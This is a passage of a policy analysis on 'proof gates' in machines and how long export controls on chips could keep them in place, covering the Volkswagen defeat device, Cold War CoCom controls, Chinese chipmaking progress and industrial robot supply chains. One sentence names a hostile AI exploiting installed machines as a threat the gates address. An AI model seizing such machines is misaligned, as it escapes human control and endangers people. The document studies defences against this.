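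Routine approval tests did not detect the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2013 they found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen recalled cars in late 2014 and claimed to have fixed the problem, but Californian regulators retested them and found that the problem remained. The company admitted using the software in September 2015, while regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 diesel models.

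A dishonest builder could likewise supply a gate that works only when it detects an inspection. Authorities would need to buy machines from ordinary dealers, test them unannounced during normal work, and pay the testers directly. The EU has moved in this direction since the scandal, with on-road emissions tests and checks on cars already on sale.

A gate is easier to test than an exhaust in one respect, since a single movement without permission proves a violation. But a hidden bypass might open only on a secret command, which ordinary use would not reveal. Testers would therefore also have to compare the circuit board and software with the approved design.

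Sampling also works better against some kinds of cheating than others. If every machine of a model has the flaw, one well-designed test can find it. If 1 percent of machines leave the factory with an ungated controller, inspectors need to test about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. A plant that builds 200,000 cars a year makes 600,000 between inspections, which normally happen every three years, so many cars could be fitted with ungated controllers before inspectors return.

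### Machines that nobody submits for approval

A person who builds a machine at home does not apply for approval. American radio rules allow someone to build up to five devices for personal use without authorization. Britain requires individual approval of a home-built car before it is driven on public roads, but this works because cars need number plates. Governments could require approval for flight controllers and motor drives sold as separate parts, as the FCC does for drones. But the FCC counts a drone component as critical only if it is designed primarily for drones, according to Mondaq's *FCC Leads Expanding Federal Restrictions On Foreign Drones*, so a general-purpose microcontroller falls outside the category.

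Approval rules also do little about machines already in use. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop further imports and sales of approved drones and parts from nine companies, but owners could keep flying theirs, according to the lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). American authorizations currently last indefinitely, although the FCC has asked for views on time limits, according to *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components*. In the UN system, a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs raises the question of what legal basis supports duties that continue after a model's production ends. Periodic inspections could help with cars. A rule that replacement controllers must have a gate could help with pumps and drives, but someone would have to write it, because Regulation 155 leaves replacement parts to other laws.

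Military equipment is a larger gap. The EU's machinery and cybersecurity laws exclude products designed for military use, but Tegmark and Omohundro include military drones among the devices they want to protect. Only the governments that own these machines could require gates in them, either on their own or by treaty.

Factories in countries without the rule could keep making ungated machines for each other and for smugglers. But exporters often prefer to build one version, and the EU, China, Japan and Britain together buy perhaps half of the world's new cars, so a rule they shared could spread well beyond them. That spread is much less likely for cheap drones and pumps, whose makers can do good business without those markets.

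### A hold that new factories do not weaken

Approving finished machines does better on the four-part test than controlling any chip supplier, at least for cars. Where approval is required, a carmaker cannot lawfully sell a new model without an approval that the government there recognises. Under the UN agreement, it can choose which country's authority to ask, but all of them have to apply the same regulation. An unapproved car is a poor substitute, because its owner cannot register or insure it. Manufacturers identify themselves when they apply, and owners can be traced through their number plates. The control should also last, because a new fab in China would not help anyone avoid the approval, though trade deals and exemptions are a bigger threat.

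The case for approving finished machines is weaker for small drones and factory machines, because parts and foreign machines are good substitutes and no authority knows who many of the owners are. An approval rule would still put gates into openly sold machines, but it would do little to stop someone who builds a machine to misuse it.

Several developments would show that an approval rule is failing:

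- Most builders seek approval from the same one or two authorities, which refuse almost nobody.
- Surveillance tests find no violations for years, and testers always follow the same published script.
- Exemptions cover a growing share of the machines sold.
- Sales of loose controllers and motor drives rise much faster than sales of finished machines.
- Owners keep old machines longer, because builders have dropped models instead of redesigning them.
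- Repair shops replace gated controllers with ungated ones, which inspectors would notice only by opening machines that have been in use for some years.

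## What Cold War controls on microelectronics achieved

The restrictions governments have placed on chips, tools and design software since 2018 are too recent to show the effects of controls over decades. The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted more than forty years, and declassified files show much of what the bloc obtained despite it.

### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept one list of weapons, one of nuclear equipment and one of dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as chips, computers and machine tools. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) gives three grounds for putting a product on the dual-use list. One was that communist countries lacked the product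 and were unlikely to fill the gap themselves, which is close to the test in the MATCH Act.

A company that wanted to sell a listed product to the bloc applied to its own government for permission. The government could approve sales of the less sensitive half of the dual-use list by itself. For the rest, it had to request an exception from CoCom, which any member could block.

CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. Its secretariat had about a dozen people and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and each member relied on its own customs officers and police to enforce the controls. A government that expected CoCom to refuse a sale could simply not ask. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American firm, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington at first refused, then supported the sale because the Soviets could already get such presses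 from France. But France had never told CoCom about its sales and would not admit to them, so CoCom turned the American company down.

### Buying, stealing and copying

The Soviet bloc legally bought what it could. Until 1980, for example, Western companies could sell it electronics-grade silicon, and it bought hundreds of tons. When it could not buy something legally, the Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology passed the request to the intelligence services, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982).

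The fullest official account is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Office of the Secretary of Defense published it, but the CIA probably wrote much of it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, remarked that the recipient might find the report's graphics and style familiar.

The 1985 paper describes two Soviet programmes. One collected single samples and documents for weapons designers, meeting about a third of the more than 3,500 requests they sent each year. The other bought production equipment in quantity, mostly through Western traders, and acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Traders may also have shipped as many as 100 million finished chips to the bloc each year. East Germany had its own organisation for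 such purchases, Kommerzielle Koordinierung, run by an officer of the Stasi (the secret police).

Samples were easy to get, and Soviet engineers used them to work out the circuits and make their own versions. The paper traces most Soviet chips to a Western original. Its examples include the KR580IK80A, a modified Intel 8080A that kept the "80A" from the American part number, and copies of Texas Instruments' 5400 and 7400 families of simple logic chips. The table adds East German copies and computers based on designs from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker. The dates are approximate, and some could be off by a year.

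| Original | Year | Copy | Year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 8008 | 1972 | U808, East Germany | 1978 | 6 years |
| Intel 8080 | 1974 | KR580 series, Soviet Union | By 1979 | Up to 5 years |
| Zilog Z80 | 1976 | U880, East Germany | 1980 | 4 years |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | K1810VM86, Soviet Union | 1985 | 7 years |
| Intel 80286 | 1982 | U80601, East Germany | 1989 | 7 years |
| DEC MicroVAX processor | 1985 | U80701, East Germany | 1989, first samples | 4 years |
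| DEC VAX-11/780 (a whole computer) | 1977 | K 1840, East Germany | 1988 | 11 years |

The six chips took an average of five and a half years to copy. The lag was shortest when a copy first appeared, then grew as the West kept advancing until the next copy. Counting from first samples also understates the lag, since a factory may need years more to make a chip in quantity. DEC's engineers knew about the copying, and in 1987 they etched on one of their processors a message in Russian about stealing the very best.

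### How far behind the bloc was

The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed most of the change to Western equipment. It also counted more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year that benefited from Western technology. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets were advancing their programmes "by several years" as a result.

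Weinberger's figures are less dramatic. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), Western technology shortened or eliminated research stages in 27 percent of the projects, while in 66 percent it only raised the technical level. Presumably, a project could count as benefiting even if its engineers had only read a useful American manual. The estimates of money saved came from the Soviet side. According to the paper, Soviet managers generally inflated savings, but these estimates are conservative.

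Two years later, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* concluded that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap. Its panel, which had held talks in eleven countries and read classified intelligence, thought that Soviet reliance on dated Western equipment might even be widening the gap. The two estimates of the lag overlap but differ on the trend, and the Academies' estimate covers more than chips.

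The panel also found that copying dense chips was generally unproductive, whereas a few key manufacturing machines could help the Soviets a lot. This fits the table, where the Intel 80286, with 134,000 transistors, took longer to copy than the 8080, with around 5,000.

The Academies estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* used the study to argue that trying to control the spread of computers and machine tools was "increasingly futile". Lichenstein's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (1987), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, defended strict controls on the grounds that NATO relied on better weapons to make up for smaller numbers. Neither argument shows how much the controls slowed Soviet chipmaking, and the Academies' panel admitted that intelligence on the subject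 was fragmentary.

The Academies published a second study, *Finding Common Ground*, in 1991, as the Warsaw Pact was collapsing. It mostly looked ahead and recommended easing dual-use sales to the former bloc where sellers could verify a civilian use, and redirecting controls towards countries that sought nuclear, chemical or missile technology. CoCom closed in March 1994.

### Good enough for weapons and factories

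The Soviet armed forces still had chips despite a lag of five years or more at the frontier. The Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that the Soviets had reached "adequacy" in nearly all important military technologies, although it expected them to fall behind again without new Western ideas. The National Academies found that some Soviet weapons in service were as modern as the West's, perhaps because American procurement was slow. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, Soviet designers also avoided the complex, multipurpose systems that Americans preferred, so their weapons had probably not strained the country's computing ability.

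Copied chips were powerful enough for basic control of a machine. The Soviet copy of the 8080 ran at about 2 MHz. A drone about 50 cm across needs at least 40 corrections a second on each of three axes, or 2,400 operations a second at 20 operations per correction. If a whole-number operation takes 500 clock cycles on average, a generous allowance for this chip, the corrections use 1.2 million cycles a second, or 60 percent of the processor. The processor would therefore have been fast enough, although the drone would have flown badly by modern standards and the sensors of the time would have been too heavy for it.

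This shows that the embargo, as governments enforced it, failed to deny the bloc ordinary controllers. Thousands of tools got through, and the bloc made many of its copies with Western tools, so it might not have had adequate chips under a watertight embargo.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

AMD, an American chipmaker, reverse-engineered the Intel 8080 without a licence and had its version on sale in 1975, about a year after the original. The Soviet copy took up to five years. Both had the chip to study, so AMD's year is a rough baseline for the basic work of copying. Up to four years of the Soviet delay therefore had other causes, which may have included the controls on tools and materials and the weakness of Soviet industry.

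There is good evidence that Soviet industry was itself weak. The 1985 paper argued for tighter controls, yet it attributed continued Soviet dependence to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, excessive secrecy and isolation from the West. The 2,500 pieces of equipment the Soviets obtained would equip roughly ten production lines, at 200 to 300 tools per line, but they were still four to six years behind after getting them. East German planners calculated in the late 1980s that a 256-kilobit memory chip cost 534 marks to make, when the world price was four or five West German marks. A shortage of good equipment would explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. Russia's leading chipmaker was still about eight years behind when it began making 90 nm chips in 2012, long after CoCom had closed, although the collapse of state funding in the 1990s makes that a poor test.

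The controls still had some effect. About two-thirds of the designers' requests went unmet each year, and the Soviet Union set aside more than $1 billion in 1980 for collecting Western technology. According to the 1985 paper, Western documents and hardware cut up to two years from advanced weapons projects and up to five from early ones, so denying them would have caused similar delays. These figures are for weapons research rather than chipmaking.

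The evidence suggests that the controls caused perhaps one to three years of the Soviet Union's typical five-year lag in copying chips. This estimate is a judgement, because we cannot observe how the Soviet chip industry would have developed without an embargo. The controls may have mattered more for the most advanced technology, where having a sample to copy was little help. The CIA did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first commercial American one.

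### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved finished machine tools. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to supply them, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, provided the computers that guided them. According to Wrubel, each machine was worth $4 million to $5 million and could move along nine axes at once. CoCom allowed only two without special permission. The companies declared that they were exporting simpler machines to a civilian customer, and Japanese officials never checked the shipment against the permit.

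This sale should have been easy to catch. Few companies made such machines, and engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to the Soviet Union six times over eighteen months to install the four machines in the main order. But Norway had six officials for export licensing, Japan had 34 inspectors, and Japan's trade ministry was also responsible for promoting exports. Governments learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading company involved reportedly wrote to CoCom in December 1985.

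According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, Japan rejected American complaints twice in 1986 and admitted the violation only in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, and Congress passed sanctions in 1988. The officer writes that the CIA also found strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had been transferring chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979, though Japan denied the transfers.

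One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviets seven to ten years of propeller development and would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion in new submarine detection. That estimate may be too high, because Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and the CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department used the case to argue for more submarine funding. Other firms had made similar sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian police had found that French, British, Italian and West German firms sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

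The case shows the risk, for a rule on proof gates, of approving finished machines from paperwork. The limit was clear and the product was the size of a room, but enforcement depended on an official comparing the machine with its description.

### What carries over to China

CoCom aimed to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, so a five-year delay was a success. The same delay would do almost nothing for a proof-gate rule, because a builder who wants an uncertified controller can use an older one. This is at least as true of China as it was of the Soviet Union, since Chinese fabs already make microcontrollers at 22 nm.

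Today's controls also face disputes among allies like those within CoCom. France sold presses that an American company could not sell, and officials in several countries saw the rules as a way to protect American industry. The Dutch have raised similar objections to the MATCH Act. Today's controls rely less on unanimity because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, but CoCom's members resented that claim too.

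Western companies depend far more on China than they did on the Soviet bloc. The bloc took less than 1 percent of American exports in 1985, so an embargo cost most Western companies little. China provides more than a quarter of the revenue of Infineon and several toolmakers, and it can retaliate by withholding chips and rare earths. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to disrupt Western car factories.

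Governments also cannot count on Chinese industry to fail as Soviet industry did. Chinese chipmakers sell to demanding customers, compete with each other, and have spent decades working with foreign equipment and engineers. If Soviet industry's own weaknesses caused more of its lag than the embargo did, the same controls should produce a shorter lag in China, at least for older chips.

CoCom also included nearly all the main suppliers of advanced chips and tools, and could exclude its target. A similar committee for older chips that excluded China would lack the country with the most fab capacity. But a proof-gate rule, unlike an embargo, does not need a target. It could apply the same requirements to Chinese, American and European machines, so China could join the committee that ran it.

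## Estimating how long a chip supply control lasts

The Western embargo probably added one to three years to the Soviet Union's delay in copying a typical chip. That estimate relies on hindsight, but a government planning a control has to estimate the control's life in advance. A control's life is the number of years before buyers can get the restricted item, or a good enough replacement, from a supplier outside the control.

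The estimate takes four steps:

1. Name the item and the worst replacement that a buyer would accept. A phone maker needs a recent chip, but the builder of a pump controller can use one designed twenty years ago.
2. Count the suppliers outside the control that already make it. If any of them has spare capacity, the control's life is zero.
3. If none does, find out how long latecomers took to match earlier generations. Then adjust for the control itself, which cuts off foreign help but gives the target a reason to catch up.
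4. Subtract the years that existing stocks will last, because a buyer with three years' supply won't feel the control until the fourth.

### How production spreads

For the second and third steps, the table uses WikiChip's *Technology Node*, which lists the firms that have had an advanced logic fab at each node and gives the date of first production anywhere. The Chinese dates are for SMIC, and those for 40 nm and larger could be off by a year.

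| Node | Firms | First production | First by a Chinese-owned firm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 27 | 2001 | 2003 | 2 years |
| 90 nm | 19 | 2003 | 2006 | 3 years |
| 65 nm | 14 | 2005 | 2010 | 5 years |
| 45/40 nm | 14 | 2007 | 2012 | 5 years |
| 32/28 nm | 10 | 2010 (28 nm) | 2015 | 5 years |
| 22/20 nm | 6 | 2012 | Later, as a variant of 28 nm | – |
| 14/12 nm | 6 | 2014 | 2019 | 5 years |
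| 10 nm | 3 | 2016 | None | – |
| 7 nm | 5 | 2018 | About 2021 | 3 years |
| 5 nm | 4 | 2020 | Disputed | – |
| 3 nm | 3 | 2022 | None | – |

SMIC's 28 nm chips reached mainstream phones in 2015, according to Electronics360 (2015). AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* (2019) dates 14 nm production to November 2019. The 7 nm date is less certain. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found the process in a Bitcoin-mining chip and put the step from 14 nm at two years. But mining chips are small and repetitive, so they tolerate defects well. SMIC's 7 nm chips did not appear in Huawei devices until 2023, and by that measure the gap was five years.

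WikiChip counts too many firms at the newest nodes. It lists five at 7 nm, including GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing that node in 2018, and four at 5 nm, including SMIC. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* classifies SMIC's latest process as a third generation of 7 nm, and SemiAnalysis, which took apart a Huawei phone processor made with that process, also places it behind the leading edge. For older nodes, WikiChip's counts leave out many smaller foundries, such as Israel's Tower, and newcomers such as Nexchip, which finished developing a 28 nm process in March 2026, according to TrendForce. They also include firms such as IBM that have since sold their fabs.

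The seven measured gaps average four years. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. It quoted Hutcheson as saying that Chinese firms were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. The lag therefore seems to have changed little after American restrictions on SMIC began in 2020.

A control imposed on a new chip the day it goes on sale would last about five to seven years. A latecomer facing no controls would need about four years to match the chip, and the Soviet experience suggests that the control would add one to three. But Chinese firms have been making chips at every node from 130 to 28 nm for more than a decade, so a control meant to deny them ordinary microcontrollers would be ineffective from the start. Only controls on the tools for making these chips still have a duration worth estimating.

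### Why old nodes have so many owners

Semiconductor Engineering's *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong* explains that new nodes need more lithography steps, new materials and new equipment. A firm has to recover the cost of these before the next node arrives. Suppose a process costs $5 billion to develop and each wafer sells for $2,000 more than it costs to make. The firm would have to sell 2.5 million wafers to break even, or 50,000 a month for just over four years. A new node has arrived roughly every two years, so only firms with very large orders can keep up.

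The difference shows in foundries' revenue per wafer. Between 2014 and 2019, it rose 13 percent at TSMC but fell 2 percent at GlobalFoundries, 14 percent at UMC and 19 percent at SMIC, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. None of those three had moved to a process more advanced than 12 or 14 nm. By 2016, only four companies were still competing to make the most advanced logic chips, according to SemiWiki's *The 2016 Leading Edge Semiconductor Landscape*.

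Old production lines, by contrast, stay open for decades on paid-off tools, and new producers keep entering the market. A chokepoint in a particular generation of chips therefore tends to weaken with age, even if nobody tries to break it.

### How using a chokepoint weakens it

The best-known account of chokepoints is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Finance, trade and the internet run through networks in which a few hubs have most of the connections. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Arm's royalty reports would give a government a panopticon effect over microcontrollers, and a ban on ASML's sales is an example of the chokepoint effect.

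*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models how countries respond when they expect a dominant country to threaten to cut off a product. Each country first decides how much to subsidise its own alternative or restrict the foreign product. The dominant country then threatens to withhold the product from firms and governments that refuse its demands. They comply only if that costs them less than losing access, so the dominant country's power is the gap between what they earn with its product and what they earn without it. Subsidising an alternative narrows that gap by raising what they earn without the product.

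In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off completely and all are worse off than in a world without coercion. The dominant country does better if it can credibly promise to limit its demands, because the others then have less reason to leave. A rule on proof gates that asked the same of every country might therefore last longer than a ban aimed at one, such as the 2025 American ban on design software, which Washington traded away within weeks.

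Power also falls much faster than market share. Clayton and colleagues' *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) argues that a rival with 10 percent of a market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. Most of the damage to the dominant supplier comes as the rival grows from 1 to 10 percent. A formula that follows from the type of production function in their model shows why:

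cost after a cut-off / cost before = (share of spending on other suppliers)<sup>−1/(e − 1)</sup>

Here e is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can swap one supplier's product for another's. If e is 3, a cut-off multiplies costs by 10 for a buyer who spends 1 percent on other suppliers, by 3.2 for one who spends 10 percent, and by 1.4 for one who spends 50 percent.

Microcontroller vendors outside the top five have about 20 percent of the market's revenue, so the model multiplies the price by 2.2. A $0.50 controller would then cost $1.12, adding 62 cents to the cost of a $2,000 machine. This assumes that the other vendors can expand at today's prices, which they could not do immediately. The model also leaves out the years it takes to build an alternative, which have to be estimated from evidence.

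### Did American controls speed up substitution?

The most careful evidence that export controls led Chinese firms to innovate more comes from an older rule. In 2006 the US government drafted a list of 77 product categories with military uses that would need a licence for export to China, and it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of the restricted products fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. These firms' research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, patent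 applications in related technologies rose by 361 percent.

These results have limits as a guide to how long a control lasts. Officials chose which products to drop partly by military relevance and by whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of firms may have differed in other ways. A firm can also hold a patent without having a working product. The 361 percent rise may also have started from a small base, since restricted suppliers were only 4.4 percentage points more likely to apply for any related patent.

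Studies of the Entity List, the American list of organisations that need a licence for nearly all American goods, give less support to the idea that controls backfire. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced both the number and the quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that another source of knowledge also shrank, as American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields compared with others.

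Listed firms also shrink. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts from 2012 to 2024 and found that listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but did not push firms measurably closer to insolvency. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether listed firms had moved business into new companies, so the true losses may be smaller. They also cite four other studies in which listed firms increased their research or patenting, which conflicts with the World Bank result from Cao and colleagues.

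The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply restricted fields, and Liu and colleagues found a much larger rise. Innovation by suppliers matters more to how long a control lasts than what happens to the listed firm, because the control stops working when someone in China can sell a replacement.

Direct evidence on replacements is less rigorous. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before allied controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* from CSIS, another Washington think tank. They supply 40 percent in etching and film deposition. CSIS credits the controls because state support since 2014 had achieved little by 2021, when chipmakers still preferred foreign tools. The argument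 is reasonable, but it has no comparison group, and Beijing was also ordering firms to buy Chinese products. Such orders alone have a poor record, though. The government aimed for 70 percent of the chips used in China to be Chinese-made by 2025 and reached about 30 percent.

An assessor could extend these trends until they reach 75 percent of domestic demand, the test in the Senate's MATCH Act. If the Chinese share rose from 12.5 percent in 2021 to 35 percent in 2025, it gained 5.6 points a year and at that rate would reach 75 percent around 2032. Bernstein's lower estimates imply a gain of about 3 points a year, which would put the date in the early 2040s. The ten-year difference comes entirely from the choice of data. Both dates are based on an average across all tools, but a fab needs every type.

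### EUV machines as a counterexample

The control on EUV lithography is the best example of one that lasts. SMIC bought an EUV machine from ASML for $120 million, for delivery in early 2019, according to AnandTech's *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*. In 2020 SMIC was planning to use EUV for its second process after 14 nm, according to AnandTech's *SMIC Details Its N+1 Process Technology*, but the machine was still not in place, reportedly because of American restrictions. SMIC has since had to work without EUV. Seven years after the Dutch government stopped sales, Epoch AI still counts ASML's EUV machines among the main chokepoints for AI chips.

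Control over EUV machines has lasted because every part of the machine is hard to copy. According to CSIS, Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. A prototype may be years from use in a fab. China has had a full incentive to replace EUV machines since 2019, so even a full incentive does not guarantee a replacement within a decade.

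Buyers can also get around a control without replacing the restricted product. SMIC made its 7 nm chips without EUV machines, by repeated exposure on DUV machines. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end chips in 2026. The EUV control still raises China's costs and reduces performance. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concludes that controls have given the United States a commanding lead in several areas of AI, but that it is unclear whether the lead will last. An assessor should therefore estimate how long a control will keep China from getting the machine, and separately how long it will keep China from getting the chips.

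Chips at mature nodes do not need EUV, so the long life of EUV controls is weak evidence of how long a control on microcontrollers would last. Immersion lithography is the closest parallel. China has its own immersion machine, but no fab is known to use it in production, and fabs abroad have used such machines for about twenty years. Five to ten years seems a fair guess for how long a ban on new immersion machines would stay effective, minus the years that stockpiled machines would last.

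### How far a control gets through the machines in use

A control protects only machines built while it lasts, so its life matters in proportion to how long the machines last. Suppose it puts a proof gate into every new machine whose chips it covers. The share of machines with a gate is then:

share with a gate = (years the control holds / years a machine lasts) × (1 − share of new machines outside the control)

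The share of machines replaced during a control is the control's duration divided by the equipment's life, up to 100 percent. With a 20-year equipment life, owners replace 5 percent of machines each year, so a control that holds for 10 years reaches 50 percent of them. If 40 percent of new machines use chips from outside the control, it reaches only 30 percent of all machines. That 40 percent matches China's expected share of mature chip capacity by 2030, although a country's share of chips may differ from its share of machines. Notebookcheck reports that Yole forecasts China will have 30 percent of all foundry capacity in 2030. With that figure in place of 40 percent, the control would reach 35 percent of machines.

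The table keeps 40 percent of new machines outside the control and varies the other two numbers.

| Machine, and how long it lasts | Control holds 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, 4 years | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Car, 15 years | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Factory controller, 20 years | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Large pump, 30 years | 10% | 20% | 40% |

If only 10 percent of new machines were outside the control, every figure would be 1.5 times as large. However long a control lasts, it can't cover more than the share of new machines it applies to, so the drone row stays at 60 percent.

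Other assumptions move the 30 percent figure less than one might expect, and mostly downward:

- If certified chips take three years to reach the market, the control has only seven useful years and reaches 21 percent.
- If owners respond by keeping machines for 25 years, it reaches 24 percent.
- If machines fail at random, so that 5 percent of all machines fail each year whatever their age, some failures are machines that already have a gate. The control then reaches 24 percent.
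- If the number of machines grows by 3 percent a year, new machines make up more of the total and the control reaches 34 percent.

Machines covered by the control keep their gates after it ends. In the 30 percent case, the share of machines with gates stays at 30 percent until year 20, when the first gated machines wear out, and falls to zero by year 30. Over those thirty years, the total protection equals that of six years with a gate in every machine.

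These percentages apply to an intruder or a hostile AI that has to use the machines already installed, not to someone who builds a machine to misuse it.

### What to track

Market share outside the control is the most useful number to follow, but it has to be measured for the particular tool or process. In an example from the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a designer who needs a second source for a power-management chip made on a 40 nm BCD process gains nothing from another foundry's 40 nm process for radio chips. Neither of the main commercial databases of fabs records these differences consistently. One lists a single node for each fab, usually its finest, so it tends to overstate capacity at each fab's newest nodes. The OECD also thinks that China's real capacity is probably higher than its own data show, and warns that companies often delay or cancel announced fabs.

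For tools, an assessor should watch for the first repeat order from a commercial fab. Once a Chinese immersion machine passes 10 percent of new sales in China, the assessor should treat the control's hold as nearly over, even if ASML still has most of the market. If the Chinese share stays near zero for several years despite heavy state spending, as it has with EUV, the assessor should lengthen the estimate.

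The other two numbers are easier to neglect. Scrappage records show whether owners are keeping machines longer than planned, and teardowns show what share of new machines contain uncertified controllers. The record should also include exemptions and trade talks, since a political decision can end a control years before Chinese factories make it ineffective.

The estimated share of factory controllers with gates changes in proportion to how long the control is expected to last. Suppose an assessor expects a control to last eight years, which would put gates in 24 percent of controllers. If a fab then places repeat orders for a Chinese replacement and the assessor cuts the estimate to four years, the share falls to 12 percent.

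## Choosing a control point for three machines

Each machine needs its own estimate of how long a control would last, because machines differ in what they need besides chips. Tegmark and Omohundro want proof gates on robots, drones and DNA synthesizers. All three run on the same kinds of cheap chip, but they differ in how many firms make them, what they cost, and which other parts a builder would struggle to replace.

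### An industrial robot

An industrial robot is usually an arm with six joints and a cabinet of electronics beside it. A computer in the cabinet plans the arm's path, and a motor drive for each joint follows that plan. The robot might contain ten microcontrollers, and the ones in the drives are the best place for a gate.

Factories installed about 600,000 robots in 2025 and now have 5 million in use, according to the trade body International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation counted 542,000 installations in 2024, as reported in Evertiq's *Global robot demand in factories doubles over a decade* (2025). The federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion. If that refers to 2024, the average robot cost about $31,000.

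Many firms make robots. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, gives ABB and Epson 13 percent of the market each in 2023, Fanuc 11, Yaskawa and Kawasaki 8 each, and KUKA 6. If no other maker had more than 4 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between 650 and 800, about the level of a market with 13 to 15 equal firms. *24 Fun Facts about Industrial Robotics*, by the blogger ameliakmichael, gives Fanuc, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA about half of world revenue, but Voronoi's figures for the four add up to 38 percent. The two sources may define the market differently.

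Neither ranking gives much information about Chinese makers, which have grown fastest. Their share of robots installed in China rose from 30 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. It slipped to 55 percent in 2025, or 195,000 robots, nearly a third of the world total. Estun, which makes its own controllers and drives, shipped more robots in China that year than any foreign brand, according to CCPIT Nanjing (2026), a trade promotion office in the company's home city.

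The precision gearbox is probably the hardest part of a robot to replace. It converts a motor's thousands of turns a minute into slow joint movement with great force and almost no play. Nearly all robot makers once bought these gearboxes from two Japanese companies, Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco, according to ameliakmichael. In an old company profile, Plant Automation Technology's *Precision reduction gears for wide-ranging support of global frontier industries*, Nabtesco claims about 60 percent of the world market for robot joints. If that was right, its share alone added about 3,600 to the concentration index.

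Japan could perhaps once have told both companies to supply only robot makers that installed proof gates, but Chinese gear makers have since weakened that leverage. Laifual sold 115,315 harmonic gearboxes (a light, compact type) in 2023 and 291,515 in 2025, while its average price fell from 795 to 571 yuan, or about $80, according to a draft prospectus published by the Hong Kong exchange operator HKEX. Laifual called the price cuts a strategic move to gain market share, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*.

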